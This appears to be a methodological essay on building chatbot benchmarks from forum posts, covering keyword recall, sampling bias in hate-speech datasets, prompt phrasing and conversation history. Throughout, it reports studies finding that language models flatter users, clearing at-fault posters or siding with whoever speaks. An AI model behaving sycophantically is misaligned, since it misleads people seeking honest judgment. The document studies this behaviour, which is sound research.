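### Precision and recall

A search's precision is the share of retrieved posts that are relevant, and its recall is the share of all relevant posts that it retrieves. A search for "companion" has low precision if it returns many advertisements for companion apps, and low recall if it misses the posts that say "boyfriend" instead.

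Precision is easy to check because the researcher can read a sample of the results, but recall depends on posts the researcher has not seen. *Hate Lingo* (2018) describes a careful keyword filter for hate speech on Twitter. To find tweets attacking a specific person, the filter kept only those that contained an explicitly hateful expression, mentioned another account and used a word like "you". Annotators judged 97.8% of a sample of the results to be hate speech, which is excellent precision. But the filter could not find attacks that used sarcasm or a stereotype instead of a slur, and the 97.8% figure does not measure how many of those there were.

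Low recall biases a benchmark score in the same way as any other gap in coverage. Suppose a forum has 1,000 relevant posts and a keyword finds 300 of them, with no irrelevant posts among them. The researcher turns the 300 posts into prompts, and the model fails on 60%. On prompts made from the other 700, it would have failed on 20%. The benchmark score is 60%, while the true rate across all relevant posts is

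0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%

The search has perfect precision, but the score is almost double the true failure rate. In general, the error is the share of relevant posts missed, multiplied by the difference between the failure rates on the found and missed posts. Here that is 0.7 × 40, or 28 percentage points. If the keyword had found 900 of the posts and the failure rates were still 60% and 20%, the error would be 4 points.

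Failure rates seem likely to differ between posts that contain a keyword and posts that don't, because people's choice of words often reflects their attitudes. A user who writes "companion" has probably already accepted that the chatbot can be one. If a model plays along with such users but answers the question when users are more detached, a benchmark built from that keyword would overstate how often the model encourages attachment. The benchmark could also understate it, if the model has learned to set boundaries when users describe a relationship openly but fails to detect attachment that they express less directly.

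### How people choose keywords

King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, tested how well people choose search terms. They told 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates at a selective college, about a set of 10,000 tweets containing the word "healthcare" from around the time of the US Supreme Court's decision on Obamacare. The participants, who could look at a sample of the tweets, were asked to list keywords that would pick out the tweets about Obamacare and leave the rest.

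The typical participant listed eight words. Together, the participants listed 149 different words, and 66% of those were each listed by only one person. In a second test, about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the figure was 59%. No two participants gave the same list. Yet most of the words were obviously relevant once somebody had suggested them. King and colleagues explain this with psychological research showing that people recognise words much better than they recall them, and that having a few words in mind can make it harder to think of others.

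They then measured how the disagreement affected the results. All 43 participants had been trying to retrieve the same conversation about the Boston bombing. For each participant's list, they retrieved the matching tweets and calculated the average sentiment, counting positive words as +1 and negative words as −1. Some lists made discussion in the month after the attack look extremely negative. Others made it look only slightly negative, and some made it look fairly positive because they picked up messages about community spirit.

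A professional researcher would probably do better than these students by trying a list of keywords, reading the results and revising the list. But INTIMA's search used one word, while the typical student used seven or eight. A sensible-looking keyword is also little reassurance, because nearly all of the students' words looked sensible too.

King and colleagues propose using a computer to suggest keywords. The researcher starts with posts found by an obvious keyword and trains a program to distinguish them from a larger pool. The program misclassifies some posts in the pool as starting posts, because they are similar even though they lack the keyword. It then lists the words typical of these misclassified posts, and the researcher chooses the relevant ones and searches again with the longer list.

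For INTIMA, this would mean looking for other posts on r/ChatGPT that resemble the relevant ones among the 698. The method could plausibly find keywords such as "lonely" or "talk to her", which a person might not think of but would recognise at once. It would work less well for people whose posts have little in common with the starting set, which is more likely when that set comes from a single keyword.

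### Estimating how many posts a search missed

Two different searches can give a rough estimate of recall without anyone reading the whole forum. The method comes from ecology, where a researcher catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If a fifth of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

Suppose one search finds 300 relevant posts and another finds 200, with 60 posts in both. The second search found 60 of the first search's 300, which is 20%. If it found 20% of all relevant posts as well, its 200 posts imply a total of 1,000. As a formula,

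total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

which here is 300 × 200 / 60. The two searches found 440 different posts between them, so they missed about 560. Chance alone makes this uncertain, and with 60 shared posts a 95% range would run from roughly 800 to 1,200.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so that finding a post with one search doesn't change its chance of being found by the other. Keyword searches are seldom independent. Suppose the forum has 2,000 relevant posts, but half of them contain no relationship language. If searches for "companion" and "relationship" can reach only the other half, the researcher might well find the same 300, 200 and 60 posts and again estimate 1,000, which would count only the posts that this sort of search can reach.

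The opposite error occurs when writers use one word instead of another. People who write "girlfriend" may have little reason to also write "companion", so the overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

| Relation between the searches | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 300 | 200 | 60 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neither reaches half of the posts | 300 | 200 | 60 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
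| Writers use one word or the other | 300 | 200 | 15 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

It helps to make the searches as different as possible. One could use keywords, while the other picks out people who post in the early hours of the morning, or follows members of a companionship forum to their posts elsewhere. With three or more searches, the researcher can detect some kinds of dependence between them by comparing the estimates from each pair. But the estimates will still leave out posts that every search is bound to miss.

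Even with a correct total, we still don't know how the model would respond to the missing posts, though the overlap data can also help a little with this. If the model fails on 60% of the prompts that only search A found and 25% of those that only search B found, its failure rate varies with the search terms, and neither figure should be used as the rate for the whole forum.

The most direct check, and the most laborious, is to read a random sample of posts that no search returned. If one in 500 of these posts is relevant, a researcher has to read about 25,000 to find 50.

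### What happened with hate-speech datasets

Researchers who build hate-speech detectors encountered these problems years before the first chatbot benchmarks. Most posts are not abusive, so a random sample contains few abusive examples, and many teams collected posts by keyword instead. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six widely used datasets and found that between 9.6% and 58.1% of the posts were abusive. They cite an estimate of 0.1% to 3% for Twitter as a whole.

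The most popular of the six was a collection of 16,165 tweets that other researchers had found with 17 search terms. Many of the tweets were about women as football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues trained a standard text classifier on this collection and found that it associated words such as "commentator", "football" and "sport" with abuse. They then gave it 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, and it labelled 70% as abusive, when at most 5% were.

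Tests within the collection did not reveal this, because the training and test tweets came from the same searches. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.5 out of 100 on those tests. Removing the 17 search terms from the text reduced it to 76.3. When Wiegand and colleagues tested the classifier on the other five datasets, it scored between 53.0 and 61.7. Two accounts had also written more than 70% of the collection's sexist tweets, and one had written 99% of its racist tweets.

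The searches affected the kind of abuse in the datasets as well as the amount. In the three datasets that began with something close to a random sample, 65% to 77% of abusive posts contained an openly abusive word. In the three whose builders had chosen topics or keywords, the figure was 33% to 51%. These builders had mostly searched for subjects that attract abuse, which brings in insinuation and stereotypes. *Hate Lingo* instead searched for hateful expressions, so it could return only posts that contained them. A keyword search can therefore make a test set either harder or easier than ordinary material.

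Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets from different websites, so the sites could explain some of the differences. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed that possibility by sampling the same source in different ways. They drew sets of 20,000 comments, some at random and some by searching for contentious topics such as immigration and feminism, and did this separately for Wikipedia's discussion pages and for news sites.

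Razo and Kübler's classifier for spotting abuse had an F1 score of 65.6 on the Wikipedia comments with random samples and 52.0 with topic samples. On the news comments, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9. Changing the sampling method changed the score by 14 points on the Wikipedia comments and 5 on the news comments, while changing the source changed it by 32 points for random samples. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source can matter more than the sampling method. This suggests that benchmark builders may achieve less by refining the keywords for one subreddit than by adding a second community.

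Nor did searching for contentious topics reliably find more abuse. It raised the abusive share of the news comments from 8.1% to 9.3%, but lowered that of the Wikipedia comments from 9.5% to 6.2%. A search for the single word "Trump" raised the share in the news comments to 13.6%. Builders who assume that their keywords have enriched a sample with difficult cases should check, because the effect can go either way. (The random samples came from collections that were not themselves fully random, so these shares don't describe the websites.)

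In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on how such datasets compare with ordinary posts. They started from a record of every tweet posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

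They then ran publicly available detectors on this sample and on existing academic datasets, and scored the detectors by average precision, which summarises how precise a detector is as it flags more posts. The average score was 40% on the academic datasets, 9.4% on the random tweets, and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short examples that researchers wrote to test particular difficulties.

Much of this gap could arise even if the detectors treat any given tweet the same way. A detector might catch 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 2% of the others. If 30% of the posts in a dataset are hateful, 94% of the posts it flags will be hateful. If only 0.7% are, as on the random day, that share falls to 22%. Moderators would face the lower figure, so it is the relevant one for deciding whether to use the detector.

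Tonneau and colleagues also found that political hatred was much more common on Twitter than in the academic datasets for eight of the twelve languages and countries, and that it made up 66% of hate in German. Detectors did better where the mix of targets in the academic datasets was closer to the mix on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76. Performance was not significantly related to the number of labelled posts available for a language or country. With only twelve cases, these results are only suggestive, particularly because India, where detectors did best, also had the most hate speech, which by itself raises average precision.

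Unlike chatbot benchmarks, the hate-speech datasets were used to train detectors as well as to test them, so some of the failures came from what the detectors had learned. *HateDay* includes one comparison that largely avoids this problem, in which researchers asked Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, whether each post was hateful, without training it for the task. In English, its average precision was 38.8% on the academic datasets and 4.6% on the random tweets, so the choice of test posts alone can change a score by a factor of about eight. Tonneau and colleagues say that bias and safety tests of language models have also relied on unrepresentative benchmarks.

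Random sampling has a serious drawback too, because it finds very few examples of anything rare. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues' *NaijaHate* (2024), an earlier study that included a representative sample of Nigerian tweets, calculated that moderators would have to review about 10,000 flagged tweets a day to remove 60% of hateful content. In *HateDay*, annotators read 20,000 Kenyan tweets and found 31 hateful ones, far too few to compare how detectors handle different kinds of hatred in Kenya.

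## Phrasing: how a forum post differs from a message to a chatbot

People describe the same problem differently to strangers than to a chatbot, so a benchmark's score could be wrong even if its posts covered the right people and problems.

Someone who posts on a forum has to explain the situation to readers unfamiliar with it, whereas a chatbot user can send an incomplete message, read the reply and add the rest later. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which compared chatbots' advice with Reddit users' advice, used Reddit partly because posters give strangers enough context to help. On r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong, "more information needed" is one of the five standard verdicts. Posters there also expect to be judged, so they have reason to defend themselves and to show that they have considered the other side.

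Here is one invented dispute in both forms. The forum post might read:

> AITA for refusing to lend my brother my car? I (29F) have lent my brother (24M) my car about once a week since his broke down in March. He has brought it back with an empty tank four times, and last month he scraped the door and didn't tell me. On Friday he asked to borrow it for a job interview. I said no and offered to pay for a taxi. He says I'm punishing him over a scratch, and our mum thinks I should have helped because he's been out of work since winter. I know he's having a hard time, but I don't think I should have to keep doing this. AITA?

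The same woman might write to a chatbot:

> my brothers mad i wont lend him my car for his interview. what do i say to him

| | Forum post | Chatbot message |
|---|---|---|
| What she asks for | A verdict on her conduct | Help with a reply |
| Background | Several months of events | Almost none |
| The other side | Her brother's and mother's arguments | Only that he is angry |
| Self-defence | The taxi offer, the empty tanks | None |
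| Community conventions | "AITA", ages and genders in brackets | None |
| Language | Full sentences | No capitals, little punctuation |
| Earlier conversation | None, so the post must stand alone | Possibly weeks of messages about the brother |

These differences can affect the grading as well as the response. Sycophancy tests built from r/AmItheAsshole often count a response as sycophantic if it doesn't suggest that the user did anything wrong. That rule makes sense for the post, at least if the community blamed the poster. But a good response to the chatbot message might just be a kind text to the brother, which the rule would count as sycophantic.

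### Comparisons of real messages

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) made the largest comparison of requests to people and to chatbots in *Show or Tell?* They started with 317,373 opening messages to ChatGPT from WildChat and kept 211,414 that asked it to carry out a task. They divided the words of each message into four categories: the request itself, context (such as background or a pasted document), any role the user gave the chatbot, and "expression" (the remaining words that deliver the request, such as "could you please"). A language model labelled the words after three rounds of training in which a person settled its disagreements with a second model.

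Zhu and colleagues applied the same division to requests Wikipedia editors made to each other and to requests on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. These two human sources closely resembled each other, but expression made up a smaller share of the messages to ChatGPT and had a less varied vocabulary. Many of the ChatGPT messages were bare commands, but the difference remained when the researchers looked only at messages with some sign of conversation, such as "you" or a greeting.

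This is good evidence that people use fewer social phrases with ChatGPT. It doesn't show that they give less background, because background counts as context, and pasting in a long document lowers the share of expression. The human requests also didn't come from advice forums. A Wikipedia editor asking a colleague to fix a citation doesn't need to justify their side of a personal conflict. The ChatGPT messages were mainly in English and date from April 2023 to May 2024, so habits may have changed since.

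*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages with more similar purposes, those that customers sent to human service agents and to chatbots. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% for grammar and 1.4% for variety of vocabulary. Informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity did not differ significantly. The informativeness result may not carry over to personal advice, since a customer has to give much the same facts about an order to a human or a chatbot.

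Zhang and Yu also cite an earlier study of chat services that combined humans and software. When users knew a human was involved, they wrote longer messages and more complex sentences, mainly because they cared about the impression they made. That motive is presumably stronger on a forum whose members vote on whether the writer is an asshole.

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) uses WildChat conversations in eight languages and reports that people adapt their wording to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to another person. It measures how far people move towards the other party's style, so its result is compatible with the findings above. People could start from a much blunter style with a chatbot and still adapt at the usual rate.

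### Style and the form of the request

A test prompt made from a forum post can differ from a real message to a chatbot in style, in lacking earlier conversation, and in any changes a language model made when rewriting it. Experiments on style give the clearest results.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They then had a fifth model alter the posts and asked again. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than the roughly 8% that changed when the models judged an identical post again. Retelling the post as an ordinary first-person account, without the forum's language, changed 21.3% of verdicts.

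Although 21% of verdicts changed, a benchmark score could move by less than 21 percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Retelling mostly moved blame from one person to both or neither. The models also received different instructions for each format, which may explain some of the changes.

The way the researchers asked for a judgment affected the models' verdicts more than the way the story was told. On a sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, balanced across verdicts, the models blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time when they had to choose a verdict, but only 9.2% of the time when they received the text with no instructions. Some of the drop came from responses that gave no verdict. Another model had to sort these free-form responses into categories, which is hard even for people. Two human annotators agreed on 66.1% of the detailed verdicts, and on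 88.7% when they only had to say whether the narrator was to blame. The fourfold difference is still too large to dismiss, and a benchmark that adds "choose a verdict" to each post could make models seem much more willing to criticise users than they are in ordinary conversation.

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments at the UK AI Security Institute that found more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and more when they spoke in the first person. A post that ends with "AITA?" is formally a question, while a chatbot user may simply say that their brother is being unreasonable. Forum posts could therefore make a model look less sycophantic than it is with users who make statements.

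Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested what happens when users reveal what they want to hear. They gave nine models eight versions of each item. One was neutral, six opened with a line expressing something like confidence, distress or a need for reassurance, and one ended by asking for an independent judgment. The items came from ELEPHANT, a sycophancy benchmark, and included r/AmItheAsshole posts whose authors the community had blamed, as well as statements that took an unsupported belief for granted. For a subset of these items, the changes in the sycophancy rate from the neutral version, in percentage points, were:

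| Line added to the prompt | Forum posts | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +15.3 | +22.4 |
| Expresses distress | +5.2 | −0.8 |
| Asks for an independent judgment | −4.2 | −19.6 |

Other wordings of the same lines gave similar results, although the effect of distress on the statements was close to zero and changed sign.

Huang and colleagues also calculate a sensitivity score, the chance that two randomly chosen versions of an item receive different labels. If *m* of the eight versions produce a sycophantic response, the item's score is *m*(8 − *m*)/28. When one version differs from the other seven, the score is 7/28, or 0.25. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, averaged 0.234 on the statements, slightly less than if one version in eight had differed on every item. Its sycophancy rate on the neutral versions, 50.3%, does not show this variation.

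The added lines were strongly worded. The request for reassurance on the forum posts almost orders the model to take the user's side, and nobody knows how often real users are that direct. Every version also kept the full forum post, so the experiment shows the effect of adding one line, not of sending a short message instead of the post.

Style can also affect tests of ability. For *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite test questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people of differing education, age, native language, occupation and other traits. They checked that each rewritten passage still contained the answer, then tested ten models on reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and data-science coding. They report that average performance differed by 20, 11 and 28 "percentage points" respectively between the best- and worst-scoring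 quarters of the invented people, but these look like relative differences. In the paper's example, one model's coding accuracy falls from 18% to 12%, which is six points, or a third.

The actual rankings of the ten models changed little. In a simulation based on a public coding leaderboard, changing the mix of styles moved a model by as much as 19 places, but the simulation kept every other model's score fixed. Styles that hurt one model on the coding test tended to hurt the others too (correlation 0.44), so changing the prompts for all of them would probably move the rankings less. The correlation was 0.84 for reading comprehension but only 0.07 for everyday reasoning. Truong and colleagues caution that the invented people don't show how any real group writes.

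### Missing earlier turns

A benchmark gives the model a forum post as the first message of a conversation. In real use, the model may already have context showing that the user is lonely, has complained about the same brother for weeks, or prefers blunt answers.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, studied how knowing the user's feelings affects a model's response. They first asked seven models to comment on the narrator's actions in 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, taking each model's majority judgment across five wordings of the instruction. They then sent each post with no instruction, as though the user had written it. The models withheld criticism in the second condition for between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the posts whose narrators they had criticised in the first.

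Li and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy towards the person being addressed. But the second condition also removed the request for an evaluation, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that this alone makes models much less critical. A fairer comparison would include the request in both conditions or in neither.

The emotional part of the experiment avoids this problem, because the post stayed the same and only the information about the user changed. The researchers told the models that the user had recently been feeling one of seven emotions. On average across models, loneliness raised the rate of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest increases, from 17.1 to 25.0 points. Since even joy had an effect, some of the increase may come from mentioning any emotion.

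For some models, it also mattered who mentioned the emotion. Claude changed little when a background instruction described the user as distressed, but when the user had mentioned the distress in an earlier message, it withheld 16 points more criticism than it did with no emotional information. Adding a note about the user's mood to a benchmark would therefore be an imperfect substitute for a conversation in which the user describes it.

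In tests on 400 posts from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, telling models that the user felt a negative emotion mostly made them avoid taking a position rather than agree with the user. For opinions that GPT-4o had disagreed with in its independent evaluation, telling it that the user was angry raised the rate at which it took no stance by 63.2 percentage points. This figure comes from only about 38 posts, but other models often shifted in the same direction. Grading only for agreement would not detect this avoidance.

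Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested models with real conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students sent their usual chatbot queries to a study website, averaging 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on r/AmItheAsshole posts whose authors the community had blamed. Each model answered with no history, with a student's conversations, and with a short profile of the student that a model had compiled from those conversations. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

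| Model | Sycophancy rate with no history | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Without any history, Gemini looked far less sycophantic than GPT 5.1, but the order would probably reverse with profiles. However, the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the response, and Jain and colleagues suggest the instruction may matter more than the facts about the user.

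Histories made of unrelated synthetic conversations with nothing about the students in them also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. So part of the effect of a real history may come just from having a lot of text before the question.

The students' conversations were about everyday matters such as coursework and recipes, and the dilemmas were other people's. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when someone spends twenty messages building a case against their brother and then asks who is right. Such a conversation could have a larger effect because the model would have repeated chances to agree. The user can also challenge an answer, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites experiments in which adding "Are you sure?" could make models abandon correct answers.

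### Posts that a model has rewritten

Benchmark builders can have a language model rewrite posts to read more like chatbot messages. Jain and colleagues did this because the original posts contained too many personal details to combine with a student's history. They told GPT-4o to write at most 100 words, hide the poster's age and gender, turn romantic partners into friends, remove any sign of whether the poster felt in the right, and end with a natural version of "Was I wrong?"

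The rewritten dilemmas are shorter than most posts, but they also describe different disputes. Someone may owe a partner more or less than they owe a friend. The community judged the original story, so its verdict may not apply to the new one, and a response that Jain and colleagues count as sycophantic could be a fair judgment of the text the model saw. This affects the sycophancy rates more than the comparisons between histories, because those comparisons used the same ten dilemmas throughout.

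Removing the poster's own view also removes a possible trigger for sycophancy. Jain and colleagues did this, as did *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), which reduced 250 r/AmItheAsshole posts to a core question and a description in neutral, non-leading language. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of a user profile, but the prompts no longer represent people who arrive with a grievance and want support.

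Kempermann and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their questions and acknowledge that a model can introduce its own biases into the prompts. Checking that a rewrite keeps the facts may not catch these biases. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's altered posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict, but the first-person retellings changed a fifth of the verdicts. Zhang and Yu found a small loss of information when a model rewrote customers' chatbot messages in the style people use with human agents. Software that identified what the customer wanted became 1.9% less accurate.

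As a control, Truong and colleagues had the same model also rewrite every question in standard American English. They could then compare one rewrite with another and separate the effect of the style from the effect of rewriting. A benchmark builder could do the same by having a model rewrite each post once as a forum post and once as a chatbot message.

Better still, the builder could ask people who had posted about a dispute to share what they told a chatbot about it. Comparing a model's responses to the post and to the person's own message would show the effect of the change of audience. Replacing that message with a model's rewrite of the post would show what the rewriting adds, and including the earlier turns of the conversation would show what the benchmark loses by omitting them.

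### Do people paste long stories into chatbots?

Defenders of harvested prompts can reply that many people tell chatbots the whole story, and may even paste in a post they wrote for Reddit. If most requests for personal advice are like that, much of the difference in style disappears.

Zhu and colleagues' results give this reply some support. They followed 2,092 regular users and found that first requests were mostly short and generic, but that users often gave more context by their twentieth. But pasted essays and code also count as context, so the change doesn't show that people were telling longer stories about their lives.

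The students in Jain and colleagues' study averaged 34,416 tokens (words or pieces of words) over 90 queries, or about 380 tokens per query. That is very roughly 290 words, including the chatbot's reply. Replies probably make up most of that, so the typical message was presumably short. But the average includes every kind of query, and a message about a quarrel could easily be much longer than one about a recipe.

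The size of the error in a benchmark made only of forum posts depends on how many real users send chatbots long, forum-style accounts. Suppose a model fails on 30% of these accounts and 20% of short messages about the same disputes. If 40% of users send long accounts, the true failure rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 20%, or 24%, and the benchmark overstates it by 6 percentage points. If 90% send long accounts, the benchmark overstates it by only 1 point.

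A random sample of chatbot conversations about personal disputes would show how common long accounts are. With 1,000 conversations from different users, the margin of error would be at most about 3 percentage points. Researchers should record the length of the opening message and how much background the user has given by the time they ask for a judgment, since a story told over ten messages may contain as much as a post. They should also search for text that matches public posts, which would identify some of the accounts that users pasted in. The proportion of long accounts may differ between services and change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports significant shifts in real prompts between periods, user groups and regions.

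Even if people often send chatbots long accounts, these may not be worded like forum posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings were first-person accounts of the same conflicts, but removing the forum's language changed many verdicts. A user's input would match the benchmark's prompt only if they pasted in a post unchanged, at the start of a new conversation and with no stored profile.

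## Risk: failure rates on selected prompts and frequency in real use

A benchmark score does not show how often people encounter a failure, even if every prompt matches a real message word for word, because that also depends on how often people send such messages. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, found that AI models cleared 42% of the people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of real conversations with its chatbot, implies that about 0.18% of those conversations contained sycophantic advice about relationships.

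The 42% is a conditional failure rate for only one kind of prompt, whereas the 0.18% is a prevalence across all use of the chatbot.

### How enrichment changes a score

Enrichment means including a higher share of failure-prone prompts than real use contains, whether deliberately or by accident. Builders often do it to get enough failures to study. Its effect on the score depends on how they choose the extra prompts.

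Suppose a model is more likely to give dangerous advice about medication than about other subjects. If a benchmark builder adds medication questions drawn at random from real ones, the failure rate on those questions will still be about right. If the builder instead keeps only medication questions that an earlier model got wrong, that rate will probably rise. Knowing how common medication questions are in real use would then not be enough to work out how often the model fails in real use.

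*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests sycophancy in ten-turn conversations, with a language model playing the user. The researchers chose the scenarios partly by whether a model failed them. They generated 1,000 candidate scenarios in pairs and tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on both scenarios in each pair. They kept the one it failed, or picked one at random if it failed both or neither.

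DeepSeek failed 42.3% of the sycophancy scenarios in the finished benchmark. If its failures were repeatable and independent within each pair, it would have failed about 24% of the original candidates, since 1 − 0.76² is about 0.42. Its failures are unlikely to be fully repeatable, so the selection probably raised its failure rate by less than this difference. The selection may also have raised other models' failure rates, but presumably by less, because they don't fail exactly the same scenarios as DeepSeek.

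Samples of real conversations can also contain more failures than typical use. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis of chat logs from psychologically harmed users, which found high rates of sycophantic messages. This may help explain how the harm came about, but it doesn't show how often sycophancy leads to harm. Suppose one user in 10,000 comes to harm, and 80% of harmed users have very sycophantic conversations, compared with 20% of everyone else. A user with very sycophantic conversations would then have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of harm.

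### What the 42% measured

ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, measures social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of the user's "face", or desired self-image. Its prompts come from two sources.

One dataset contains 3,027 open-ended advice questions from earlier studies that compared human advice with advice from language models. The researchers used software to group the questions by topic and kept only groups of personal questions with no clear right answer. The remaining topics were romantic relationships, emotional fatigue, social disconnection, existential dilemmas, and identity and growth.

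Because these questions have no right answer, the researchers compared the models with people who had answered the same questions. GPT-4o graded both sets of answers.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping, not of changing the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

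The models accepted the user's framing 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people. People presumably accepted it because it was often reasonable, so we need the human rate to interpret the models' rate, which is not a 90% failure rate.

The other source is r/AmItheAsshole. The researchers treated the verdict in each post's top comment as the community's judgment, and took 2,000 posts where the poster was judged at fault and 2,000 where the poster was judged not at fault. They counted a model as sycophantic if it cleared an at-fault poster. On average, eight models cleared 44% of at-fault posters when they had to choose a verdict and 40% when they answered freely. The 42% is the average of these two rates. In the forced-choice version, the rate ranged from 18% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 65% for Llama 3 8B. Companies have since replaced these models.

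The 42% is a share of at-fault posters only, so the even split between verdicts doesn't distort it, but the split does affect figures that combine both groups. When GPT-4o had to choose a verdict, it blamed 48% of the at-fault posters and 5% of the others, so when it blamed a poster, the community agreed about 91% of the time. If only a fifth of posters had been at fault, the community would have agreed about 71% of the time.

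A model that blamed every poster would have a sycophancy rate of zero but be useless for advice. The not-at-fault posts also provide a check for this. Gemini cleared the fewest at-fault posters, but it also blamed 47% of those the community had cleared.

The standard in this test is the opinion of people who vote on r/AmItheAsshole. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect the views of Reddit's demographic, and that advice between strangers may differ from advice in close relationships. They cite research showing that the community tends to judge people not at fault, though other critics find Reddit users too harsh. Norms also differ between cultures. Someone who refuses to let an elderly parent move in might get a sympathetic verdict on Reddit but a much harsher one from their relatives.

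The models were more lenient than the community, but not equally lenient to every poster. They were more likely than average to blame at-fault posters who mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to clear those who mentioned a husband or boyfriend. Cheng and colleagues report that the community's verdicts already showed this pattern and that the models exaggerated it.

### Scores from 2026

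Recent papers on leading models mostly use a different measure from the one behind the 42% figure. It pairs a post whose author the community cleared with a retelling from the other person's side, and counts a model as sycophantic if it clears both narrators. This depends less on Reddit's norms, since it mainly measures whether the model sides with whoever is speaking. But some disputes are nobody's fault, and because the models could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", a model could be counted as sycophantic for correctly clearing both people.

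In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave 1,000 of these pairs to four models, each through its API, the connection that developers and most researchers use, and through the consumer website. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides.

| Model | Through the API | On the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
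| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Both columns used the same prompts. Companies may give their consumer chatbots extra instructions, such as to be warm, but the study could not identify the cause of the difference. A benchmark run through an API can give the wrong conditional failure rate for ordinary users even if its prompts are a perfect sample of the prompts those users write.

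Instructions can have a large effect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini cleared both sides in 24.6% of 1,591 pairs with no special instructions, in 19.4% when told to prioritise accuracy, and in 62.7% when told to prioritise agreement.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports the forced-choice version of the 42% figure, but for small open models. SmolLM3 3B answered "not at fault" for 66% of at-fault posters, OLMo 3 7B for 90%, and Tülu 3 8B for 99%. Tülu also gave that answer for both sides in 99.7% of the paired disputes, so it seems to give it almost regardless of the story. This may be a fixed habit more than sycophancy. These results can't show whether leading models have improved since 2025.

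The grader is another source of uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues found good agreement between GPT-4o and human graders in 2025, but Klem and Peters found much less agreement on newer models' responses to posters who were at fault. They compared GPT-4o with two people on responses where the two people agreed. GPT-4o counted 52% of these responses as accepting the user's framing, while the people counted 30%. GPT-4o counted 39% as using indirect language, while the people counted 20%.

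Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o marked 65% of Reddit users' responses to at-fault posters as accepting the poster's framing. In Klem and Peters's API tests, the four models' rates were between 45% and 63%. By this measure, the models accepted the framing no more often than the community that had blamed the posters, although ChatGPT's rate rose to 93% on its website.

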